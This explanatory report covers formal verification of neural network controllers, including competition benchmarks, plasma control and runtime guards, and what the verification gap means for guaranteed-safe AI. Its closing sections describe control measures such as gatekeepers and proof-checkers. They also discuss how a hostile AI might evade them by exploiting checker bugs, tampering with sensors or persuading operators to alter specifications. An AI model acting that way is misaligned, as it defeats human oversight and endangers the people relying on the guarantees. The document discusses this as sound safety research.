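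Engineers also distil policies for reasons other than verification. *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026) compresses a large policy into a compact network so that it fits the hardware of a power converter. The closest tokamak example is *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026), which trains one recurrent network to reproduce the internal memory of several plasma models, because running all of them in real time would be impractical. This compresses an input to the policy instead of the policy itself, and that network's memory would add to the state that a proof has to cover. Nobody appears to have verified a distilled policy and then used it to control a plasma.

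### Training a network for tight enclosures

A network can also become easier to verify without becoming smaller. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced a method that trains on sets of inputs instead of single points, and Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to control. At each step, their algorithm surrounds the observed state with a small box of half-width ε and passes the box through the policy as a zonotope. The centre of the resulting set is the command that the simulator receives. Training rewards good commands as usual but adds a penalty proportional to

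(1/ε) × ln(width of the command set).

Because of the logarithm, halving the width lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the set is wide or narrow.

The competition's navigation benchmark tests the effect of this kind of training. A simulated robot has to drive around an obstacle to reach a goal. The benchmark's two policies have the same architecture and specification and differ only in their training. The table gives Sasaki and colleagues' results and, where they report it, the number of boxes into which the tool divided the initial set.

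| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 boxes | 22 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result | 33 s, 225 boxes |

CORA was 181 times faster on the second policy, and CROWN-Reach was six times faster, so the benefit extends to tools that do not use zonotopes. But this comparison covers only one pair of networks, and part of the gain may come from the route the second policy takes around the obstacle. Wendl and colleagues found a similar pattern with slightly smaller networks. Across their benchmarks, set-based training allowed proofs with measurement errors up to nine times as large as other training methods did. Training against individual worst-case errors, a common way to make networks robust, did not improve the verified results.

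The penalty discourages a policy from responding to the state, which it must do to control the plant. In the one-dimensional example, the policy u = −gx stabilises the plant only if g is above 0.4, but the command set is narrowest at g = 0. The reward has to counteract this effect. In Wendl and colleagues' tests, the penalty made one quadrotor policy reach its target altitude more slowly. The problem could be worse for TCV's tall plasma, where a weak response would let the instability grow.

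Set-based training also takes longer, with its two versions needing 1.9 and 5.3 times as long as standard training on the navigation task. But the algorithm passes sets only through the networks, not the plant, so in principle it could train a plasma policy with a simulator such as FGE. Verifying the policy in closed loop would still require a plant model whose reachable states a tool can enclose. Wendl and colleagues lacked such a model for a simulated hopping robot, so they tested robustness but could not prove it.

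Other methods make the proof part of training, for example by training a policy together with a Lyapunov function. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses sets to train and verify a barrier function at the same time.

### Verifying a guard instead of the policy

Zhu and colleagues kept the network as the main controller and used their formula as a backup. At every step, a guard predicts the next state under the network's command. If that state lies inside the invariant set, the command is executed. Otherwise, the formula supplies the command for that step. Every step therefore ends inside the set whatever the network outputs. Because the proof doesn't depend on analyzing the network, the method works equally well for a policy with a hundred parameters or seven billion.

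In the one-dimensional example, the backup u = −x keeps every state between −1 and 1 inside that range. At x = 0.9, the guard accepts a command only if 1.2 × 0.9 + 0.5u lies between −1 and 1, so u must be between −4.16 and −0.16. If the network outputs 0, the guard replaces it with the backup's command, −0.9. In Zhu and colleagues' pendulum simulations, the guard never replaced a command, and across their experiments it typically added at most a few per cent to the computing time.

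König and colleagues point out that this moves the difficulty to the guard. The guard has to stay in place for as long as the policy is in use, and it needs a plant model to predict the next state. If the model in the example could be wrong by 0.1 per step, the guard would have to keep its predictions within 0.9, and at x = 0.9 it would reject any command above −0.36. The backup brings every state to within 0.7, so the scheme can tolerate errors of up to 0.3, beyond which the guarantee fails for this range of states. Limits on the commands matter too. If u could not exceed 0.3 in either direction, no controller could bring the state back from beyond 0.75, so the guard would have to act before the state passed that point. An override can even cause a failure, as the minimum heating power did in the DIII-D experiment described earlier.

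With a guard on TCV, no one would have to analyze the policy's 266,280 parameters, but they would still have to deal with the plasma model's roughly 100 state variables. Someone would have to find an invariant set in those variables for a backup controller, and the guard would have to estimate the state from magnetic measurements. The guard would also have to make its prediction within the 50 microseconds the network already uses, or run alongside it on separate hardware. Conventional magnetic controllers are natural candidates for the backup because they are much simpler than the network, but a history of successful discharges does not establish the set of states from which they can always recover.

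## How fast is the gap closing?

Verification of fixed problems is getting faster, but verified systems have hardly grown. The largest network and the largest plant with complete proofs in the ARCH-COMP competition were the same in 2026 as in 2023. Neural controllers for fusion devices have not grown much either, so the gap between them and verified controllers is roughly constant. The gap between verified controllers and robot models with billions of parameters has become far wider.

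### Eight years of the competition

ARCH-COMP has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. In that first year, three tools attempted five benchmarks and verified fewer than two each on average (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*). *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) reports ten benchmarks, three more than in 2021, and results well ahead of any earlier year.

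Each instance in the table is one controller paired with one specification. A tool settles an instance by finding either a proof or a counterexample. The last column counts instances that no tool settled for the full initial set, excluding statistical results. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | Tools | Benchmarks | Largest network | Most state variables in a benchmark | Most state variables in a complete proof | Longest complete proof, in steps | Unsolved instances |
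|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 4 | – | – | 12 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 3 | 7 | – | 12 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 4 | 10 | as in 2023 | 12 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 3 | 10 | at most 1,000 neurons and 5 hidden layers | 12 | 12 | 50 | 1 of 20 |
| 2024 | 5 | 12 | the same | 12 | 12 | 50 | 2 of 23 |
| 2025 | 5 | 12 | the same | 12 | 12 | 50 | 2 of 23 |
| 2026 | 4 | 12 | the same | 12 | 12 | 50 | 2 of 23 |

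The network sizes come from statements in the reports, which repeat them almost word for word every year. The 12 state variables for 2020 and 2021 belong to the airplane benchmark, from a collection of examples Maleki and Sidrane wrote for the 2020 competition. From 2024 on, CORA also has a 500-step proof for the cart and pole, but only from a reduced initial set.

In the early years, the share of instances that the tools settled rose from 60 per cent in 2021 to 75 per cent in 2022 and 78.3 per cent in 2023, according to the 2023 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. The 2023 figure represents 47 successes, including counterexamples, in 60 attempts, with three tools each facing 20 instances.

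Progress on this measure then almost stopped. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach took part every year from 2024 to 2026, and the benchmarks stayed the same. They settled 55 of 69 possible results in 2024 and 56 in both 2025 and 2026. Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 verdicts as essentially unchanged from 2025.

### Faster proofs of the same problems

Since 2023 the organizers have run every tool on the same server model, so computing times are comparable from year to year. The table gives times in seconds for problems whose specifications did not change in the years shown.

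| Tool and problem | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, quadrotor | 358 | 215 | 30 | 33 |
| CORA, cart with rotating weight (safety) | 25 | 15 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| JuliaReach, cart with rotating weight (safety) | 1,491 | 184 | 232 | 66 |
| JuliaReach, unicycle | 61 | 37 | 16 | 7.1 |
| JuliaReach, double pendulum | – | 1,520 | 2,399 | 825 |
| JuliaReach, attitude control | 1.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
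| NNV, cart with rotating weight (reach, sigmoid) | 4,074 | 410 | 118 | – |
| CROWN-Reach, quadrotor | – | 3,465 | 3,485 | 3,466 |

CORA's quadrotor proof became 10.7 times faster in three years, or about 2.2 times faster each year. JuliaReach's proof for the cart with the rotating weight became 23 times faster, or 2.8 times faster each year. But CROWN-Reach's time for the quadrotor did not change, and JuliaReach became seven times slower on attitude control.

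Better algorithms explain only part of these gains. JuliaReach used the same 240 boxes for the cart with the rotating weight in 2023 and 2024, but its 2024 numerical settings were much coarser, which probably accounts for most of that year's eightfold speedup. In the 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, CORA's developers say they tuned its parameters for every benchmark. CORA's quadrotor time fell from 215 to 30 seconds that year. Each new problem would need its own tuning.

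The largest improvement in 2026 was in JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum, which took 14 minutes, down from 40, a factor of 2.9. The same proof had taken 25 minutes in 2024, so the gain over two years is a factor of 1.8. Sasaki and colleagues explain that changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code considerably, so the developers restructured their Taylor-model libraries.

Akinwande and colleagues report that, outside the competition, CLIPPER ran between 3.5 and 1,000 times as fast as earlier mixed-integer tools. No mixed-integer tool competed from 2022 to 2026, so this comparison does not measure progress over the competition's fastest tools. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds in discrete time, while CORA proved the continuous-time version in eight seconds on different hardware.

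A tool that relies on splitting can solve only slightly larger problems even after a large speedup. If it becomes s times faster, it can divide each of d variables into s^(1/d) times as many parts. A thousandfold speedup allows 5.6 times as many parts with four variables, but only 1.8 times as many with twelve. CORA's tenfold gain on the quadrotor would allow about 1.2 times as many.

### Which new problems have the tools solved?

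CORA's first proof for the quadrotor, in 2023, was probably the most important advance of the past four years. Linear approximations of all the neurons were too loose, so CORA automatically refined them where they caused the most error. In the same year, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, verified two more controllers for the cart with the rotating weight.

In 2024 the ARCH-COMP organizers changed three benchmarks to make them more challenging. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) lists a slightly smaller initial set for the single pendulum and wider permitted ranges for the double pendulum and the airplane. These changes made the specifications easier for the controllers to satisfy but harder for the tools to verify. In 2023 both pendulum benchmarks violated their specifications, so a tool could settle each instance by finding one bad trajectory.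 After the change, the single pendulum and one double-pendulum controller satisfied theirs, so the tools had to enclose every trajectory. JuliaReach had found a counterexample for that double-pendulum controller in five seconds, but took 25 minutes to prove that it met the new specification.

The tools met this challenge the same year. CROWN-Reach, a newcomer, solved 21 of the 23 instances, including both pendulums and a new navigation benchmark. In 2025 CORA verified the standard navigation controller by repeatedly splitting the initial set, but CROWN-Reach had already verified it. No tool has solved a previously unsolved instance since 2024.

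Partial results show some progress that these verdicts leave out. In 2023 JuliaReach could verify spacecraft docking only for a starting region two metres wide in each position and 0.02 metres per second wide in each velocity. The full region is 36 metres by 0.56 metres per second, so the proof covered

(2/36)² × (0.02/0.56)² ≈ 0.000004

of its volume. In 2024 JuliaReach verified the full range of positions and half the range of each velocity, or a quarter of the volume. That is about 64,000 times as much, although the verdict for the complete benchmark remained "unknown". CORA's published plots suggest that it also enlarged its initial set for the cart and pole between 2024 and 2025.

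Such gains have not continued everywhere. JuliaReach's docking region was the same in 2026 as in 2024, and its reduced starting range for the quadrotor has stayed at ±0.004 since 2023.

### Have the problems become larger?

The competition's problems have grown mainly in the number of control steps. Of the two benchmarks added in 2024, the cart-pole task raised the longest horizon from 50 steps to 500, and the navigation task set no new maximum on any measure.

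Network size has been unchanged for even longer. The largest network with a complete proof, the 20,801-parameter safety controller for the cart with the rotating weight, is part of a benchmark from a 2019 paper by Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan. Tools now verify this network much faster, but the competition has not replaced it with a larger one.

In both 2023 and 2024, the organizers proposed adding plants that switch between different sets of equations and plants described by neural networks. They also suggested a contest on unseen problems, in which developers could not tune their settings. The 2026 competition included none of these. Sasaki and colleagues say they kept the old benchmarks because several remain unsolved and a stable set makes progress easier to track, but they also call for larger networks, richer plant dynamics and harder specifications.

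### How much have deployed policies grown?

Small, fast controllers show no steady growth. The walking robot ANYmal used a network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons in 2019. With 12 outputs, one for each joint motor, these layers contain

256 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 12 + 12 = 34,444

parameters after the input layer. Loon's much slower balloon controller had more than two million in 2020. The TCV plasma controller had 266,280 in 2022, and the largest plasma controller of known size from 2026 has 198,145. Another controller from 2026 has only 1,382.

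These machines perform different tasks, so the figures do not form a true time series. Still, they suggest that better plasma control has not required ever larger networks. Network size seems to depend more on sensors, computing deadlines and the difficulty of the task than on the year.

Robot models that interpret images and instructions have grown much faster. Google's RT-1, from 2022, had 35 million parameters, and the largest version of RT-2, from 2023, had 55 billion. OpenVLA in 2024 and the larger of the two Helix networks in 2025 had seven billion each. From RT-1 to Helix, size grew 200-fold in three years, or nearly sixfold per year. Sizes jumped when developers switched to large pretrained models, then fell after RT-2.

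Helix also makes the two groups harder to separate, because even its fast network has 80 million parameters. If other developers adopt this design, fast robot controllers could become too large for current closed-loop verification tools, even if plasma controllers stay small.

### The trend on each measure

The table compares the competition's largest complete proofs with examples of deployed policies. The largest proofs were the same in 2023 and 2026. Each ratio is the deployed figure divided by the verified one.

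| Measure | Largest complete proof | Deployed in 2022 | Deployed in 2025 or 2026 | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, plasma controllers | 20,801 | 266,280 | 198,145 | 13 to 10 |
| Parameters, robot models | 20,801 | 35 million | 7 billion | 1,700 to 340,000 |
| Control steps, plasma controllers | 50 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 200 to 240 |
| State variables in the plasma model | 12 | about 100 | 386 | 8 to 32 |

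For plasma controllers, the gap in network size has barely changed. The ratio fell slightly only because the largest known network from 2026 is smaller than TCV's, not because a tool verified a larger one. The gap to robot models grew by a factor of 200, mostly by 2024.

The gap in control steps has also stayed about the same for complete proofs. Counting CORA's reduced cart-and-pole proof would lower the latest ratio from 240 to 24, a one-time improvement that came with a new benchmark in 2024. The increase in state variables is less meaningful, because it compares models of two different tokamaks. Xing and colleagues' 386-variable model for EXL-50U is more detailed than a TCV model with about 100 variables, but that doesn't mean the plasma is four times as complicated.

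Outside the competition, Shen and Chou computed reachable sets for larger systems, with up to 72 state variables, but one result from 2026 does not establish a rate of growth.

The quality of the plant model is harder to express as a ratio. All the competition's benchmarks from 2022 to 2026 have explicit equations. Outside the competition, the gap is narrowing for weaker guarantees, which tools can now give about learned plant models and cameras. A deterministic proof about a machine without reliable equations is still as difficult as before.

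Extending these trends gives no closing date, since the largest verified network did not grow at all between 2023 and 2026. A date requires an assumption about future growth. Suppose verified networks grew tenfold every three years, about the rate at which CORA's quadrotor proof became faster. They would reach the size of the TCV policy in

3 × log₁₀(266,280 / 20,801) ≈ 3.3 years,

and seven billion parameters in 16.6 years, if robot models stopped growing. Matching the network's size would still leave the plant model, the number of steps and the width of the initial set. Nothing in the competition's record supports a tenfold growth rate for network size, so these figures show only how much the answer depends on the assumption.

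### Is the flat trend real?

The unchanged results partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. CROWN-Reach had already settled 21 of the 23 instances in 2024, so it could settle at most two more. A tool that became able to handle networks ten times as large would show no improvement in the results, because the competition includes no networks of that size. The 64,000-fold increase in the size of JuliaReach's docking region also produced no new verdict.

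But the two unsolved problems are good evidence of a real limit. Docking has gone without a complete proof in at least four competitions, and the cart and pole in three. If the tools can't handle long horizons and tight specifications even on these small plants, they are unlikely to be able to verify a controller over a 10,000-step plasma discharge.

The flat trend is therefore good evidence of a limit on horizons and specifications, but not on network size.

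A new method could also break the trend, and extrapolating from three quiet years would not predict it. The competition's biggest advances came in jumps, often when a new tool or technique arrived. CORA and another new tool, POLAR, joined in 2022, when results far exceeded those of earlier years. CORA's automatic refinement made its quadrotor proof possible in 2023, and CROWN-Reach solved nearly everything in its first year.

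Branch and bound over the whole control loop, as in CLIPPER, is the most plausible way to close the gap, especially if it runs on GPUs. A similar combination of linear bounds and splitting has already greatly improved open-loop verification. CROWN-Reach still analyzes the plant on CPUs, which may be why its quadrotor time has not improved.

The early results are encouraging but don't yet show such a jump in closed loop. CLIPPER did not solve the quadrotor or docking problems, and it still relies on splitting. It may therefore extend proofs to larger networks and longer horizons on small plants well before it helps with a 100-variable plasma model.

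A simple experiment could test whether the tools or the choice of benchmarks has kept verified networks from growing. The competition's organizers could train quadrotor controllers with 10,000, 100,000 and a million parameters, keeping the plant, initial set and specification the same. If current tools verified the larger controllers, the flat trend in network size would mostly reflect the choice of problems. If they failed, the results would measure how proof difficulty grows with network size, which the competition did not measure in its first eight years.

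## What does the gap imply for proposals to build guaranteed-safe AI?

The gap counts against any plan to prove that a very large neural network is safe in the open world, but the main proposals mostly avoid that task. Instead, a large AI would produce something easier to check, such as a program, a plan or a proof. The difficulty of checking would then not depend on the network's size, and AI can now do much of the proof work. The remaining problems are finding an accurate model of the world and stating what counts as safe, both of which are hard even for a single tokamak.

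### What the proposals ask for

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model. Formally, the verifier computes or bounds

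ψ(π, m), a number between 0 and 1,

where π is the policy, m the world model and ψ the specification. ψ could be the probability that the system never causes a certain kind of accident. The world model gives a set of probability distributions for the next state, so it can represent both chance and ignorance about the odds.

A closed-loop proof has the same three components, and its world model is the plant model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale. The table applies their definitions to the proof for the competition's quadrotor.

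| Component | Lowest level | Highest level | Quadrotor proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | about 3: equations that experts can audit |
| Specification | 0: none | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts | 3: one limited property, written by hand |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check | 9: a sound proof |

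A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 requires a bound on how much of the state space remains unchecked after a finite time, which rules out ordinary testing and automated searches for failures. The quadrotor proof meets this standard, but the world it models is tiny. Dalrymple and colleagues also want guarantees for household robots, medical diagnosis and plans to stabilise the climate.

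*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful computers should run only *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware in drones, DNA synthesisers and other devices would check such proofs before the device acts. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof-checker, and humans would keep control of the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify easily. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code.

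They also argue that proof is the only way to control a superintelligent AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find. This argument is convincing for a computer program that the axioms describe completely. For a physical machine, the lack of a proof shows only that some system consistent with the axioms violates the property, and the real machine may not be that system.

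### ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple initially directed. The original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The AI systems would act only through a "gatekeeper" that checked their outputs.

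The plan has since changed considerably. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it later dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and turned to cybersecurity instead. Projects from the first call continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains.

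Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Neural controllers remain within its scope. Ammann concedes that a direct proof that a network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and favors trained certificates, such as learned Lyapunov functions. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists active work on trained certificates, including a University of Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates, which extend the idea to systems with random behavior. The programme ends in late 2027.

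These changes are weak evidence about whether guaranteed-safe AI can work. ARIA's stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics around it, not failed attempts at proof. But the cancelled call would have funded the demonstrations most relevant to controllers, so the programme will now produce less evidence on that question.

### The argument from the gap

A sceptic could argue as follows:

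1. Nobody can yet prove that a network with a few hundred thousand parameters will keep a well-studied machine within its limits for a full run.
2. Guaranteed-safe AI would require such proofs for networks with billions of parameters, acting in surroundings that people understand far less well than a tokamak.
3. Proof methods will not improve quickly enough to make up the difference.

Therefore, guarantees for advanced AI are remote.

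The claim about present tools is accurate for the TCV controller, though nobody appears to have made a serious attempt. But describing the failure in terms of parameters is misleading, because open-loop tools have proved properties of a network about 500 times as large as TCV's. The main obstacles at TCV were the plasma model, the 10,000 control steps and the fast instability, and all three would remain for a policy a tenth of the size. The case therefore provides little evidence about how difficulty grows with network size, and better evidence of how hard it is to prove anything about a complicated plant.

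### Does anyone have to verify the large network?

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows the verifier to check an AI's output instead of the AI itself, which can remain a black box. A large AI could therefore design a controller small and regular enough to verify, or build a guard around a larger one. Small controllers can be good enough for real machines, as the position controller on EXL-50U shows.

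Converting a trained network into code works best when the network has learned a compact rule. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted a Python program from the network, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training set. Control policies may have no compact rule. The decision tree that imitated a simulated running robot's policy was larger than a typical network for the same task.

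An AI's output is easiest to check when it is complete before it is used. A verifier can spend hours checking a DNA order or a piece of software. Controlling a plasma doesn't allow that delay, and a list of voltages fixed in advance wouldn't work because the vertical instability quickly magnifies any small error. The AI would have to output a feedback policy, so the verifier would again have to check a closed loop, with a smaller network but the same plant.

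Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time and switching it to a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds. Shorter horizons make proofs much easier, but the next proof has to finish before the current one expires. CORA needed 33 seconds to verify 50 steps of the quadrotor's flight. On TCV, 50 steps last 5 milliseconds, so even a proof as easy as the quadrotor's would have to finish 6,600 times faster. A 33-second proof would be fast enough for Loon's balloons, which made one decision every three minutes.

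Guaranteed-safe AI therefore does not require proofs about networks with billions of parameters. The sceptic's other objection, that an AI's surroundings are poorly understood, still stands, because proofs about a small policy or a single plan also require a world model.

### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to this objection. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. The model could allow a range of possible human actions, for instance, instead of predicting one. This reply is sound, and control engineers use bounded disturbances in the same way. But wide uncertainty can make it impossible to prove anything useful. The verified results for aircraft collision avoidance, for example, hold only under narrow assumptions about how the pilot responds.

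They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate model of the world, so an accurate enough model must be possible. But the TCV experiments suggest that such an AI could succeed with a model too poor to support a proof. Degrave and colleagues' simulator was accurate enough to train a policy that worked on the real machine, yet nobody has a guaranteed bound on the simulator's error. Acting successfully takes less accuracy than proving success in advance, because feedback corrects many small mistakes during operation.

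Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI also argue that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write models down, but the assumptions can still be false.

### Would a probabilistic guarantee be enough?

The definition of guaranteed-safe AI does not require certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of a weaker guarantee. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification over n steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

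(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a 99 per cent chance of no model error over the quadrotor's 50 steps, ε can be about one in 5,000. Over TCV's 10,000 steps, it has to be about one in a million. If errors at different steps were independent, showing with 95 per cent confidence that ε is this low would take about three million steps without a model error, or 300 one-second discharges. That is a realistic number of experiments, but more would be needed because errors cluster. A power supply that sticks at zero current, for instance, makes the model wrong for many steps in a row. Researchers would also have to detect every model error, including errors in the boundary, which they cannot measure directly.

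Purely statistical bounds, such as those from conformal prediction, hold only under the conditions the data came from. Dalrymple and colleagues write that one should assume these conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations, so they reject purely empirical evaluation. Probabilistic guarantees are therefore much more useful for a machine that does the same job many times than for an AI system that people want to use for things nobody has done before.

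### Machine-written proofs on a new scale

Progress in automated proof is the best argument against the claim that methods will improve too slowly. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that could prove 82.6 per cent of the theorems in a standard library, but conceded that AI was not yet good enough for their plan. By autumn 2026 AI had completed two of the largest formal proofs ever written.

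Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, more than five times as many as Lean's main mathematical library, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. People set some priorities but wrote none of the mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, according to a technical account by Anthropic.

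Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports an even larger project to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report that the work exposed a problem in one published argument and that they proved the result another way.

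Both projects had human proofs to follow, whereas nobody has written a proof that a plasma controller is safe. But Anthropic reports that Claude has also found new mathematical results and formalised many of them while working out the proofs, so the lack of a human proof to follow matters less than it might seem.

The competition's flat record is therefore a poor guide to future proof methods. Its tools run fixed algorithms that split sets and bound functions, while an AI prover can look for a shorter argument. For example, suppose a Lyapunov proof requires

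x² − xy + y² ≥ 0 for all x and y.

On a box from −r to r in both variables, interval arithmetic gives a range from −r² to 3r². The lower limit is negative however small the box is, so splitting never finishes near zero. But the identity

x² − xy + y² = (x − y/2)² + 3y²/4

settles the question at once, because squares cannot be negative. Finding such identities, and the invariant sets and Lyapunov functions that go with them, is the kind of search that AI provers could take over.

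The spacecraft-docking benchmark would be a good test for an AI prover because it is still unsolved, even though its plant is small and linear. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to solve it with one.

AI could also prove that the verification software is correct. The largest stability certificate for a neural policy required checking 2.7 billion boxes, and a Lean proof with one line per box would be more than 60 times as long as Axiom's. Proving once that the box-checking program is sound, and then running it, would be far more practical. Such a proof could have caught the coding error that invalidated an earlier certificate.

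A trained network is a less promising target for short proofs because its weights follow no obvious pattern. Finding a violation in a ReLU network is also NP-complete, so most complexity theorists would expect some safe networks to have no short proof of safety. This is another reason to have AI write controllers that are easy to verify.

### What proof-writing leaves open

AI provers could also solve part of the plant problem. The full plasma simulator FGE and its linear approximation are both mathematical models, so a prover could in principle bound the difference between them over a whole region of states. No proof can bound the difference between FGE and the real plasma, which requires measurements. Effects missed in simulation have included stuck power supplies and unexpectedly high pressure on real tokamaks. AI could suggest better models and useful experiments, but the data would still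 have to come from the tokamak.

Proof also cannot supply the specification. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Lean's library. No library contains an agreed definition of safety for a plasma controller, let alone for a household robot. Even the verification competition's short specifications have gaps, such as the one that lets the cart run off its rail.

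Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point for defining harm. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative event would have led to a better one. To use this definition, someone has to choose the default, assign a value to every outcome and model what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that this would be difficult in a complex world model. They suggest that AI could help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

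The proof-checker has to be trustworthy too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends extra tests before anyone relies on Lean code that an AI wrote. Making a checker trustworthy is more manageable than modelling a plasma, because a checker can be small. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for another proof language that is only 300 lines long. But under their plan a hostile superintelligence would be looking for bugs in the checker, so it would have to be essentially perfect.

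### Critics and their answers

The most direct criticism is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, no one could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions to derive strong guarantees.

The work on controllers supports only part of this. A proof can cover a range of starting conditions, so it does not need exact ones, and an engineer can replace incomplete rules with a simple model and an error bound. Such a bound may be easy to test for a cart or a quadrotor. Nobody has one for the TCV plasma, and it is hard to say what one would look like for a living organism.

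Replying to Dickson, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. Omohundro expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, along with AI that is much better at mathematics. The second prediction has already held up well, but better mathematical AI would only reduce the labour of proof and wouldn't supply the missing scientific knowledge. In another comment, Omohundro wrote that makers of self-driving vehicles would need formal models at several levels and machine-checkable certificates that the whole system is safe. Those certificates would depend on models of traffic and pedestrians.

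Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that provably safe DNA screening would require knowing what any given sequence does in the body, and compares this to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A narrower specification could require a synthesiser to refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens. This needs no model of the body, but it would not stop a new pathogen. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

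An older objection is that a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physics changes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel giving this warning. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are reliable in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Their answer is convincing for controllers. The errors at TCV come from the simplifications that make a simulator fast enough to use, not from any doubt about the laws of electromagnetism.

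### Software and adversaries

Controller verification is a poor guide to what can be guaranteed about software, where ARIA now plans to concentrate, because engineers design processors to follow an exact instruction set. A model of the processor, which is the "plant" in this case, can therefore be almost perfect. Ammann cites HACMS, an American research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers, including on a helicopter that could carry people. Writing such proofs for large systems used to take too much work. That is the obstacle AI provers are best placed to remove. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration, a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems, could therefore succeed even if nobody ever verifies a plasma controller.

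Work on controllers also doesn't test how proofs hold up against deliberate opposition. Unlike an unstable plasma, a capable AI or a person using one might search for an assumption that a proof left out, and exploit it by, for example, tampering with a sensor or persuading an operator to change the specification. To counter this threat, Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper-proof hardware with proofs of its own. Their plan also depends on a global standard under which powerful hardware would run only proven code. Better verification tools would not settle the political question of whether governments and companies would accept such a standard.
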